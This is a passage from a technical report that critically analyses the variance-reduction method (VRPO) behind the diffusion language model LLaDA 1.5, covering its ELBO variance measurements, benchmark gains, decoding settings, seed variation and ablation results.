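The likely reason is that the fixed-timestep test used one copy per ELBO. Zhu and colleagues write only that they kept the estimator settings of the first test, which had six. If the test used one copy, the average of the four values, 10.6, should be compared with the one-copy gradient variance of 13.0. Masking would then account for 10.6 of the 13.0, and the random timestep for the remaining 2.4.

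Under the same interpretation, the score's variance can also be split between masking and the timestep. Masking noise averages 0.8, and the four-copy test implies a total of 8.8 for a single copy, which leaves 8.0 for the timestep. The next table uses both splits to calculate the expected variance for every shared-mask configuration.

| Timesteps × copies | Score, measured | Score, calculated | Gradient, measured | Gradient, calculated |
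|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 44.0 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 × 2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 × 4 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The calculated score variance for 4 × 1 and the calculated gradient variance for 1 × 1 match the measured values by construction. Most of the other calculated values are close, except the one-copy score variance and the gradient variance for 2 × 2. The fit is rough because four timesteps only approximate an average over all timesteps, and none of the four is near 0. It still supports the formula on which optimal allocation is based.

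It also suggests that the timestep causes about 90% of the score noise even after mask sharing. In the four-token example, sharing had reduced the timestep's part of the noise to less than half for "It is in France". For the gradient, by contrast, about 80% of the noise comes from the choice of which tokens to hide.

The gradient is noisiest at t = 0.2, where few tokens are hidden and each has a large weight. The score is noisiest at t = 0.8, possibly because the two models' predictions differ more when they have little context.

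Zhu and colleagues instead conclude from the fixed-timestep test that the gains come from allocation and mask sharing, not from choosing particular timesteps, because the score variance differs by only a factor of two between timesteps, far less than the reduction from their own techniques. But the factor of two compares only the masking noise at different timesteps. The test fixes the timestep, so it excludes the noise from drawing the timestep at random.

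A score computed from four masked copies at one random timestep has a variance of 7.3, about nine times the average variance at a fixed timestep. Stratified sampling of the timesteps could remove much of the noise that the random timestep adds to the score, but it would help the gradient less.

Rojas and colleagues measured the variance of single ELBOs on web text, without preference pairs or a reference model, and found that most of it also came from the random timestep. They attribute this to the wide range of masking levels, from nearly intact to fully masked input, which changes the loss far more than the choice of which tokens to mask at a given level.

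Rojas and colleagues found that the timestep accounted for most of the variance, even though their formula masks each token independently, which adds masking noise. The timestep's share should be even larger with the fixed-count formula that LLaDA 1.5 uses. This result therefore agrees with the split calculated above for the score, although neither team measured the other's quantity. Rojas and colleagues split the variance of the loss value, so their finding does not conflict with the large masking noise in the gradient.

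### Mask sharing and the correlation between the models

With four copies, turning off mask sharing raises the score variance from 2.2 to 2183.7, about a thousandfold, and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 47. With that much noise, the gradient weight is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in about 96% of draws when the true score is 0.

By the formula for shared masks, reducing the variance a thousandfold requires a correlation of about 0.999 between the two models' ELBO estimates for the same answer, or a higher correlation if the estimates' variances differ.

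Zhu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the policy's and the reference's ELBO estimates. They gave both models the same masked copies of 128 examples, four per ELBO, and computed the Pearson correlation at several checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Correlation | Shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.999985 | 0.000015 |
| Step 40 | 0.999962 | 0.000038 |
| Step 60 | 0.999927 | 0.000073 |
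| Step 80 | 0.999890 | 0.000110 |
| Step 100 | 0.999848 | 0.000152 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 0.999152 | 0.000848 |

The correlation stays high, but the shortfall grows 57-fold from step 20 to the finished model. Because the shortfall determines the remaining noise, sharing becomes less effective as the policy moves away from its starting point. Taken at face value, the last row still gives a reduction of about 1,200-fold, close to the thousandfold effect on the score.

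The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem uses the correlation over random maskings of one fixed answer, while Zhu and colleagues computed it across 128 different examples. An answer of 500 tokens usually has a much lower ELBO than an answer of 20 tokens under both models, so the two models' estimates would correlate strongly even with separate masks.

Suppose that 90% of the variance across examples comes from real differences between answers, on which the models agree perfectly. An overall correlation of 0.999152 would then correspond to a correlation of only 0.9915 for a fixed answer, and sharing would cut the noise about 120-fold. The correlations' p-values, all below 10⁻⁵, do not help here because they only rule out zero correlation. The direct comparison of score variances with and without sharing is better evidence for the theorem's assumption.

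The gradient's variance increases much less, from 2.5 to 10.6 without mask sharing, a factor of 4.2. Mask sharing affects only the weight σ(−ŝ), which lies between 0 and 1 however noisy the score is.

A simple calculation gives an increase of the right size. Take a true score of 0 and treat the weight as independent of the other noise in the gradient. With an exact weight of 0.5, the gradient variance is 0.25 V_∇, where V_∇ is the variance of the score's gradient. With very large score noise the weight is close to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the variance becomes

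$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_\nabla + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\mu\|^2$$

where μ is the average gradient of the score. The first term alone doubles the variance. The second appears because the noise switches the pair's whole contribution on or off. A factor of 4.2 results if ‖μ‖² is about 2.2 times V_∇, which is possible but which nobody has measured.

Zhu and colleagues write that lower score variance generally leads to lower loss and gradient variance. The last row of their table is an exception, since four copies with separate masks have 50 times the score variance of one copy with shared masks but a lower gradient variance (10.6 against 13.0). Score variance is therefore a poor guide to gradient noise when two configurations differ in both budget and mask sharing. By gradient variance, which directly affects the parameter updates, extra copies matter at least as much as shared masks.

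### The loss curves

Zhu and colleagues plot the training loss over 500 steps for all six configurations and for naive ELBO-DPO. The loss axis runs from 0.4 to 1.0 with shared masks and from 10 to 70 without them, so they need two panels.

A policy with no preference between the answers has a true loss of 0.69, but sampling noise biases the loss upward and can raise it into the tens. For Gaussian noise with the measured variance of 2183.7 around a true score of 0, the average loss is about 19. For naive ELBO-DPO, with four times that variance, it is about 37. Both values fall within the range of the second panel.

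They report that the variance-reduced runs have smoother curves, a faster decrease and a lower final loss, which they regard as consistent with more stable optimization. The smoothness is good evidence, since the techniques should remove random jumps in the loss. The height of the curves is harder to interpret because each curve shows that run's own noisy loss. A lower curve can mean that the policy ranks the answers better, or only that noise inflates the loss estimates less.

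This ambiguity also affects the panel with shared masks. The inflation is at most an eighth of the score variance, so its limit is 0.13 for eight copies, 0.28 for four, and 0.59 for two copies at each of two timesteps. These limits are large for a panel whose vertical axis spans only 0.6. A fairer comparison would score all the finished policies on the same pairs, with one large budget and shared masks, but Zhu and colleagues do not report this test.

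They also did not measure the bias of the loss on the real model, which they say is difficult to do. Instead, they illustrate it with a simulation that draws 1,000 Gaussian numbers at each of ten variances between 0.1 and 1.0 and passes them through log σ. Both the bias and the variance of the result grow with the variance of the input. The lowest score variance they measured, 1.0 with eight copies, equals the highest variance in the simulation.

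### Why the loss variance is so small

Under the linear approximation in the tightness theorem, the loss variance is σ(−s)² times the score variance, or about a quarter of it when the true score s is near 0. In the four-copy test with shared masks, the loss variance is 0.0031 and the score variance is 2.2. Their ratio is 0.0014, about 180 times smaller than a quarter. The theorem's upper bound holds easily, but the approximation is far off. There are three possible explanations, all conjecture.

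#### Batch averaging

The program may have computed one loss per batch of 16 pairs but a separate score for each pair. If so, the expected ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.016 under the 1/m rule for batches in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues. That is still 11 times the measured value.

In the test without mask sharing, averaging over the batch explains nearly all of the gap between the variance of the score and the variance of the loss. The noise is too large for the linear approximation, but Gaussian noise of variance 2183.7 around a score of 0 gives a loss variance of about 744 per pair, or 47 per batch of 16, compared with a measured value of 62.

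#### Scaling by β

The score includes the factor β = 0.2, and the published score variances probably include it too. If they left it out, the true variances would be 25 times smaller, because variance scales with β², and the gap would also shrink. But the score variance without mask sharing would then be 87, with a standard deviation of 9, and a policy with no preference would have an average loss of about 4. The loss curves without mask sharing are much higher. The published values also cannot both omit β and be affected by batch averaging, because the loss variance per pair would then be 62 × 16 = 992, and it cannot exceed the score variance of 87.

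#### Positive scores and heavy tails

The checkpoint had already learned from preference data, so many of its scores were probably above 0, where the loss is flatter. Batch averaging explains part of the gap, and a score of about 1.7 on every pair would explain the rest. The scores need not all be that high, because the ratio gives most weight to the noisiest pairs. Long answers can have both larger scores and more noise, so a minority of long, well-learned pairs could produce most of the score variance and very little of the loss variance.

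Heavy tails would have the same effect if the extreme draws mostly raise the score, as happens in the worked pair. With one copy and shared masks, most of the score variance there comes from the one draw in 16 that hides only "Spain", the word the policy has learned to avoid. That draw raises the score by 1.8, into a region where the loss is nearly flat. The loss variance is 0.018 and the score variance is 0.21, a ratio of 0.085. The linear approximation gives a ratio of 0.21.

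## Benchmark results of LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues compared LLaDA 1.5 on nine public benchmarks with LLaDA 8B Instruct, its starting point, and with a model they trained using naive ELBO-DPO. LLaDA 1.5 scored highest on all nine. Its lead over LLaDA is large and solid on school mathematics, but on most of the other benchmarks it is small enough that chance or decoding settings could explain much of it.

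### The training recipe

The 350,000 preference pairs come from an internal collection. Zhu and colleagues removed samples with personal information or offensive content, deleted near-duplicates, and used reward models to select the best remaining samples. They then replaced some preferred answers with output from state-of-the-art language models, but did not say which models they used or how many answers they replaced. They published the weights of LLaDA 1.5 and two sample pairs, so other teams can test the model but can't train on the same data.

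Creative writing makes up about 35% of the pairs, knowledge questions 18%, language-processing tasks 16%, mathematics 14%, recommendation tasks 7%, code 5% and reasoning 3%. Safety and all other categories make up the remaining 2%.

In one of the two sample pairs, the prompt lists three statements about the model's own intelligence and asks it to choose one, answering in capital letters. Only the preferred answer is in capitals. The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the water cycle. The preferred answer gives the right option with an explanation, and the rejected answer is the single letter "B".

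Training made one pass over the data in about 405 GPU hours, with β = 0.2 and a batch size of 64. The learning rate rose to its peak over 15 warm-up steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

If the batch size of 64 counts preference pairs, one pass through the training data takes about 5,500 steps, but the published loss curves stop at step 500. The batch size may instead count packed sequences of 4,096 tokens. With about 11 pairs per sequence, the pass would end near step 500, and the model would have received only a few hundred updates.

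Zhu and colleagues added an instruction-training loss, with a weight of 0.05, to the DPO loss. Their 2025 preprint does not mention this loss but reports the same scores for LLaDA 1.5 as the 2026 version, so both probably describe the same training run. If the extra loss used the preferred answers, the model also learned by imitating those answers, some of which stronger models had written. Neither version reports results for a model trained on the preferred answers alone, which would have shown how much imitation contributes.

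### Scores on nine benchmarks

The first six scores in the table are percentages of correct answers or, for IFEval, of instructions followed. The Arena-Hard score is the percentage of comparisons won, and the last two scores are out of ten.

| Benchmark | Task | LLaDA | Naive ELBO-DPO | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
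| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | Python functions that must pass tests | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | Short, basic Python programs | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests, compared with a fixed rival model's answers | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
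| AlignBench | Questions in Chinese | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations of two turns | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Zhu and colleagues group the last four benchmarks under "alignment", by which they mean following instructions and giving good answers in conversation. None of the four is designed to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth, so the gains are not evidence that LLaDA 1.5 is safer or more honest. A later section covers other teams' tests of its safety.

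A case study in the preprint illustrates the kind of skill IFEval measures. The prompt asks for a joke about Zoe and bubbles with at least three placeholders in square brackets. LLaDA used one placeholder and failed the check, while LLaDA 1.5 used eight and passed, although its joke makes little sense.

In one mathematics case, a bus carries 84 passengers, with five men for every nine women, and the task is to find how many women remain after 20 get off. LLaDA divided 84 by 14, took the resulting 6 as the number of men, and concluded that 9 women remained. LLaDA 1.5 multiplied the 6 by 9 to get 54 women and correctly answered 34. Zhu and colleagues chose these cases, so the examples illustrate the improvement but do not measure it.

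Naive ELBO-DPO raised LLaDA's score on five benchmarks and lowered it on four, and most of the changes were very small. It achieved nearly half of LLaDA 1.5's gain on GSM8K and four-fifths of its gain on AlignBench, so preference training helps on some tasks even when the ELBO estimates are very noisy.

Zhu and colleagues report only one training run of this baseline and don't say whether they tuned its decoding settings, though they tuned those of the other two models. They also ran all training without a hyperparameter search, and a learning rate that suits a low-noise method may not suit a noisy one.

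The LLaDA 1.5 paper also compares the model with others on mathematics. On GSM8K, LLaDA 1.5 scored 83.3, just ahead of the 82.1 of d1-LLaDA, a version of LLaDA that another team trained to reason using reinforcement learning. LLaMA 3 8B scored 78.0 and Dream 7B, another diffusion language model, scored 77.2. However, the prompts contained no worked examples for d1-LLaDA, four for LLaDA 1.5 and eight for Dream, so small gaps mean little. On MATH, LLaDA already led this group with 42.2 before any preference training.

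### The gains in test questions

One percentage point equals 50 questions on MATH but fewer than two on HumanEval. The next table uses the size of each benchmark's test set to convert the gains into numbers of questions. GPQA comes in several sizes, and the three scores above match whole numbers of correct answers only for the 198-question version. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, calculated as if each had answered a separate random sample of questions.

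| Benchmark | Questions | Gain over LLaDA | Gain over naive ELBO-DPO | Gain over LLaDA, points | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 62 | about 34 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | about 20 | about 50 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 198 | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 5 | 7 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| MBPP | 500 | 9 | 7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| IFEval | 541 | about 22 | about 23 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

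The IFEval figures are approximate because the scores do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts. Zhu and colleagues may have averaged several versions of the score.

The GSM8K gain is three times its standard error, and no other gain is as much as twice its standard error. The standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models answered the same questions and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Correcting them requires knowing which questions each model got right, but the published results give only totals.

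LLaDA solved 81 HumanEval problems and LLaDA 1.5 solved 86. Even in the most favourable case, where LLaDA 1.5 solved everything LLaDA did and five more, this difference just misses the usual 5% significance threshold. If both models were equally good, all five differences would favour the same model one time in 16, or about 6%. The evidence would be much weaker if LLaDA 1.5 gained 15 problems and lost 10.

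### Three training runs

Scores can also vary by chance between training runs, because a different random seed gives different masks. Zhu and colleagues trained two more models with new seeds and evaluated all three on the six benchmarks that don't need a judge. The table shows their results and the average of the two extra runs, which is calculated from the mean and accurate to about 0.1. The "published run" produced the LLaDA 1.5 scores above.

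| Benchmark | LLaDA | Published run | Mean of three runs | 95% interval | Average of the two extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 81.4–84.3 | 82.7 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 42.2–43.8 | 43.2 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 33.1–38.3 | 35.1 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 50.3–53.7 | 51.8 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 40.4–44.1 | 42.1 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 62.8–67.4 | 64.6 |

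The intervals lie entirely above LLaDA's score on three of the six tasks (GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval), although Zhu and colleagues write that this holds for most tasks. On MATH the interval starts exactly at LLaDA's score, and on GPQA and MBPP it includes LLaDA's score. With only three runs, the intervals are wide, extending about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

All six means are still above LLaDA's scores, which makes it unlikely that the training had no effect. The intervals treat the test questions as fixed, so they measure how reliably VRPO improves the score on these questions. The HumanEval interval therefore doesn't establish a general improvement in programming, because a different set of 164 problems could give a different result.

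The published run beats the mean on every benchmark except MATH. It gained 4.0 points on IFEval and 3.6 on GPQA, while the other two runs averaged gains of about 2.4 and 1.8. The preprint already contained the published scores and had no extra seeds, so Zhu and colleagues probably did not pick the best of three runs. Luck may explain some of the difference. Another likely cause is that they tuned the decoding settings on the published run and then reused them for the new seeds. The means are the better estimate of VRPO's performance.

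The naive baseline has no repeat runs across seeds. Its GSM8K score is 2.2 points below the VRPO mean, more than three times the standard deviation across VRPO's seeds (0.6). Its MBPP score is 0.9 points below the VRPO mean, about one standard deviation.

### GPT-4 as the judge

A version of GPT-4 judged the answers on Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench. Zhu and colleagues did not test these benchmarks with several seeds because a judge model adds its own variance. That variance is a reason to repeat the measurement more often, so the evidence for the three chat results is weaker than for the other six.

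MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so GPT-4 scores 160 answers. A gain of 0.1 in the average equals 16 extra points in total, such as one more point on every tenth answer. Both averages are rounded, so the real gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.2. On Arena-Hard, the 4.3-point gain corresponds to roughly 21 of 500 requests. LLaDA 1.5 still loses most comparisons there, since it scores below the 50 that a model as good as its rival would get.

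Judge models tend to favour longer answers. This could matter here because LLaDA often stops too early, and preference training may have taught it to write more. In the sample pair about the water cycle, the preferred answer is a full paragraph and the rejected one is a single letter. Longer answers may also be better, and comparing answer lengths would help separate the two effects.

The preprint's abstract lists the 4.3-point gain on Arena-Hard among the main results, but the limitations section lists Arena-Hard and MT-Bench as benchmarks where the benefits are limited. The 2026 version keeps the claim in the abstract and no longer lists the limitation.

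### General knowledge

In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues also tested both models on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.5 | 66.0 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.0 | 35.7 | −1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 74.6 | 74.7 | +0.1 |
| ARC-C | 88.5 | 88.5 | none |

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 questions, so the loss of 1.3 points is about 156 questions. The loss is 2.1 times the standard error, calculated as above, so it is better established than any of the gains except the one on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it is an "alignment tax", a loss of basic ability as a side effect of training a model to human preferences, and say that the question needs more research. The 2026 version leaves the table out of its account of the experiments, which gives the impression that LLaDA 1.5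 improved on every benchmark.

### Three decoding methods

A masked diffusion model needs a rule for choosing which tokens to fix first, unlike a left-to-right model, which has one natural order. The choice of rule affects the scores far more than preference training does. Zhu and colleagues used three methods for choosing the order.

Diffusion sampling follows the theory most closely. The program fixes the answer length in advance. At each step, the network fills all the masked positions with its most likely tokens, and the program keeps a random selection of these and masks the rest again. Kept tokens never change.

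Low-confidence remasking works the same way but keeps the tokens to which the network gives the highest probability. In the example "It is in France", with one token fixed per step, the reference model initially gives each short word a probability of 0.5 and "France" only 0.2. Low-confidence remasking writes the short words first and the country last, when the probability of "France" has risen to 0.8. In a quarter of runs, diffusion sampling would choose the country first, based only on the prompt. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes a variant called confidence thresholding, which keeps every token above a set confidence and so fixes more tokens per step where the model is more certain.

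Block-by-block decoding, which Zhu and colleagues call semi-autoregressive sampling, generates the answer in chunks from left to right. Nie and colleagues, who used the method for the instruction-trained LLaDA, allow either random or low-confidence remasking inside a block.

Zhu and colleagues ran both models with all three methods on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decoding method | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Difference |
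|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Diffusion sampling | 53.2 | 55.7 | +2.5 |
| | Low-confidence remasking | 69.4 | 70.3 | +0.9 |
| | Block by block | 78.6 | 83.3 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval | Diffusion sampling | 12.2 | 17.1 | +4.9 |
| | Low-confidence remasking | 49.4 | 47.0 | −2.4 |
| | Block by block | 47.6 | 52.4 | +4.8 |
| IFEval | Diffusion sampling | 55.2 | 59.4 | +4.2 |
| | Low-confidence remasking | 62.2 | 60.1 | −2.1 |
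| | Block by block | 61.7 | 66.2 | +4.5 |

On GSM8K, switching LLaDA from diffusion sampling to block-by-block decoding adds 25 points without further training, about five times the gain from VRPO. On HumanEval, low-confidence remasking quadruples LLaDA's score.

*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) independently reports that low-confidence remasking raises LLaDA 1.5's HumanEval score by 33.0 points over random remasking, close to the 29.9 in the table. With low-confidence remasking, the original LLaDA solved 57 problems that it had failed with random remasking, and failed only 4 that it had solved.

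LLaDA 1.5 scores higher than LLaDA in seven of the nine comparisons, but lower on HumanEval and IFEval with low-confidence remasking. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge these losses only by saying that the gains hold across "most sampling strategies", and do not explain them. The losses are as uncertain as the gains, since the HumanEval difference is only four problems. Still, these results give no reason to expect an improvement from switching to LLaDA 1.5 if one keeps using low-confidence remasking.

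The main results compare each model's best score across decoding methods. On HumanEval, LLaDA scores 49.4 with low-confidence remasking, and LLaDA 1.5 scores 52.4 with block-by-block decoding. The reported gain of 3.0 points therefore reflects changes in both the weights and the decoding method. When both models use block-by-block decoding, the gain is 4.8 points, so comparing best scores did not exaggerate LLaDA 1.5's improvement on this benchmark.

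Training on the ELBO treats every unmasking order as equally likely, and diffusion sampling is the only sampling method that comes close to this. LLaDA 1.5 gains on all three benchmarks with diffusion sampling, as one would expect if the training worked as intended. However, diffusion sampling also gives the lowest scores, so few people would use it.

### Tuned settings and the end-of-text token

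Zhu and colleagues tuned the decoding settings separately for each model and benchmark. They tried answer lengths of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and block lengths of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. A full search would cover 27 settings, five with the whole answer as a single block and 22 with blocks shorter than the answer. They report the best result and mention no separate validation questions, so they appear to have chosen the settings using the test scores.

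This inflates the scores of both models. If the scores of the 27 settings differed only by chance, the best would beat the average by about two standard deviations. The inflation should mostly cancel in the difference between the two models' scores, but on benchmarks as small as HumanEval and GPQA, what remains could be a noticeable part of a gain of five or seven questions.

The two models had the same best settings only on Arena-Hard and AlignBench. LLaDA 1.5 did best with block-by-block decoding on all nine benchmarks, while LLaDA did best with a single block on GPQA, HumanEval, MBPP and IFEval. On GPQA, the best answer length was 64 tokens for LLaDA and 256 for LLaDA 1.5, which leaves more room to reason before choosing an option. A note to the list of settings labels the single-block cases as diffusion sampling, but in the table of decoding methods, LLaDA's scores of 49.4 on HumanEval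 and 62.2 on IFEval come from low-confidence remasking, and diffusion sampling does much worse. In the note, the term probably means any decoding without blocks.

Both models also needed a correction for the end-of-text token, which marks where an answer ends. During instruction training, Nie and colleagues padded short answers with these tokens to equal length within each batch, and trained LLaDA to predict them like any other token. Zhu and colleagues found that LLaDA therefore produces too many of them. Low-confidence remasking can make this worse, because an end-of-text token predicted with high confidence in the middle of an answer becomes permanent at an early step. LLaDA's output ends at the first end-of-text token, as *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes, so any later text is lost.

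Zhu and colleagues set the confidence of the end-of-text token to zero, so that the sampler keeps it only after all the other tokens. This raised LLaDA's HumanEval score from the originally reported 47.6 to 49.4, a gain of three problems, and they use the higher score as the baseline. The comparison is fairer as a result, since some of LLaDA 1.5's gain might otherwise have come from fixing truncated answers.

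In a second example from the preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that the same correction raised LLaDA's MATH score from 26.6 to 27.4 with the original decoding settings. LLaDA scores 42.2 on MATH in the main results, so better settings apparently added about 15 points to the unchanged model, and VRPO then added 0.4. Anyone comparing published scores of diffusion language models should therefore check the decoding settings before attributing a difference to the training method.

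### A test on public data

To check that the gains do not depend on their internal data, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on Math Step DPO 10K, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs that compare individual steps of mathematical reasoning. They used the same training and evaluation protocol.

| Model | GSM8K | Change | MATH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 78.6 | – | 42.2 | – |
| Naive ELBO-DPO | 77.1 | −1.5 | 42.1 | −0.1 |
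| VRPO | 78.8 | +0.2 | 42.6 | +0.4 |

Naive ELBO-DPO lost about 20 questions on GSM8K, and VRPO gained about three. The methods rank in the same order as with the internal data, but VRPO's improvement on GSM8K is 0.2 points instead of 4.7, well within the variation between seeds. With one run per method, this result is better read as no change, although Zhu and colleagues describe VRPO's results as "consistent improvements". The 1.7-point gap between the methods is more informative and suggests that variance reduction prevented some loss of accuracy.

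The dataset's size could explain the small effect. It has one thirty-fifth as many pairs, so a single pass takes about 156 updates if the batch size is measured in pairs, or about 14 if it is measured in packed sequences. In the second case, training would end before the 15-step warm-up was complete.

The internal data include 49,000 pairs on mathematics, about five times the whole public dataset. Because these make up only 14% of the 350,000 internal pairs, Zhu and colleagues argue that their results show VRPO can align a diffusion model with "only a small amount of domain-specific data". The absolute number of pairs weakens that argument, as does the run that used only public mathematics data, which barely improved on LLaDA.

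## Ablation experiments: how much of the gain comes from lower variance

LLaDA 1.5 beat naive ELBO-DPO on all nine benchmarks, but the methods differ in both sampling budget and mask sharing, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or alters one part of a method at a time. They trained five more models with other settings and ran the same benchmarks on each.

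Column headings in the table give the number of timesteps times the number of masked copies per timestep. All models used mask sharing except the one in the "separate masks" column.

| Benchmark | 1 × 1 | 1 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 4 × 1 | 8 × 1 (LLaDA 1.5) | 4 × 1, separate masks | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| MATH | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 0.8 |
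| GPQA | 34.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval | 50.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| MBPP | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 2.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 15.6 | – |
| AlignBench | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | – |
| MT-Bench | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 | – |
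| Average gain over LLaDA, first six | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.73 | 2.48 | 2.92 | 1.27 | 1.3 to 2.0 |

Each entry in the last column is twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single runs, estimated from the three VRPO runs with different seeds. This standard is lenient because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the noisier configurations may vary more than VRPO does. Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench have no entry because those evaluations were not repeated.

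Comparing five models with the 4 × 1 model on six repeated benchmarks gives 30 gaps, of which only four stand out. The one-copy model scores lower than the 4 × 1 model on GSM8K, and the 1 × 4, 2 × 2 and separate-mask models score lower on HumanEval. Chance alone would produce one or two such gaps. The averages in the last row are steadier and easier to compare, although they give the 164 problems of HumanEval as much weight as the 5,000 of MATH.

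The decoding settings for the ablations are also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues list settings only for LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. If they reused LLaDA 1.5's settings, the comparison slightly favours the eight-copy model, since they tuned those settings on that model.

### One, four and eight copies

The most convincing effect in the ablations comes from raising the budget from one copy to eight, with one copy per timestep. Scores improve on all nine benchmarks. GSM8K rises from 80.1 to 83.3, about 42 more correct answers, and IFEval rises from 63.9 to 66.2, about 12 more prompts followed correctly.

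Most of the gain is reached with four copies. The average gain over LLaDA rises from 0.75 points with one copy to 2.48 with four and 2.92 with eight, and no single benchmark changes noticeably between four and eight. The difference between four and eight is probably luck, because the published eight-copy run was the above-average one of three seeds, whose mean gain is 2.4 points. A single four-copy run matched that mean with half the computation, so there is no evidence that a team with limited hardware needs eight copies.

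### Four copies at one timestep or at four

The 4 × 1 and 1 × 4 models took the same amount of computation to train. The model trained with a separate timestep for each copy scores higher on all nine benchmarks, including 82.8 against 81.4 on GSM8K and 84 problems against 79 on HumanEval, though the margin on Arena-Hard is only 0.1. These results are not decisive, because they come from one pair of training runs, and a run that turns out well tends to do well on several tests at once.

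The 2 × 2 model matches the 4 × 1 model on science questions and instruction following, but trails it on code by four HumanEval problems and nine MBPP problems.

Using four maskings instead of one at a single timestep quadruples the computation but raises the average gain only from 0.75 to 0.88. This fits the finding by Rojas and colleagues that most of the variance in an ELBO estimate comes from sampling the timestep.

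### With and without mask sharing

Removing mask sharing from the four-copy model raised the score variance about a thousandfold. The model then solved 77 HumanEval problems instead of 84, a drop of 4.2 points. LLaDA had solved 81 before any preference training. Scores fell by less than a point on GSM8K and GPQA and by 1.6 points on MBPP. The IFEval score barely changed, and the MATH score rose by 0.1 points.

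The HumanEval loss is about four times the standard deviation expected between two runs. Because that standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even this loss narrowly falls short.

Removing mask sharing raises the Arena-Hard result from 13.9 to 15.6, the highest in the table (the full method gets 14.3). The increase is roughly eight more wins in 500 comparisons, judged once by GPT-4, so it may well be noise. Still, the model with the best Arena-Hard result also has by far the largest score variance in the table.

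The one-copy model with mask sharing can also be compared with naive ELBO-DPO, which differs only in using separate masks. With sharing, IFEval rises from 62.0 to 63.9 and Arena-Hard from 11.9 to 13.5, and the model solves four more HumanEval problems. But GSM8K falls from 80.7 to 80.1, and MBPP, AlignBench and MT-Bench also fall slightly.

HumanEval is the only benchmark where sharing helps by more than a point at both budgets. With four copies, the advantage on IFEval nearly disappears, and sharing does worse than not sharing on Arena-Hard. Averaged over the six benchmarks that need no judge, sharing adds 0.5 points with one copy and 1.2 with four. With two seeds, gains of this size could be due to chance, but sharing requires no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

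### Splitting the headline gains

We can use these runs to roughly divide LLaDA 1.5's gains over LLaDA by source. The table starts with LLaDA, followed by the results of adding naive ELBO-DPO, then mask sharing, and then going from one copy to eight.

| Benchmark | Naive ELBO-DPO | Add mask sharing | Go from one copy to eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.1 | −0.6 | +3.2 | +4.7 |
| MATH | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
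| GPQA | +1.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| HumanEval | −1.2 | +2.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| MBPP | +0.4 | −0.8 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| IFEval | −0.2 | +1.9 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Arena-Hard | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +4.3 |
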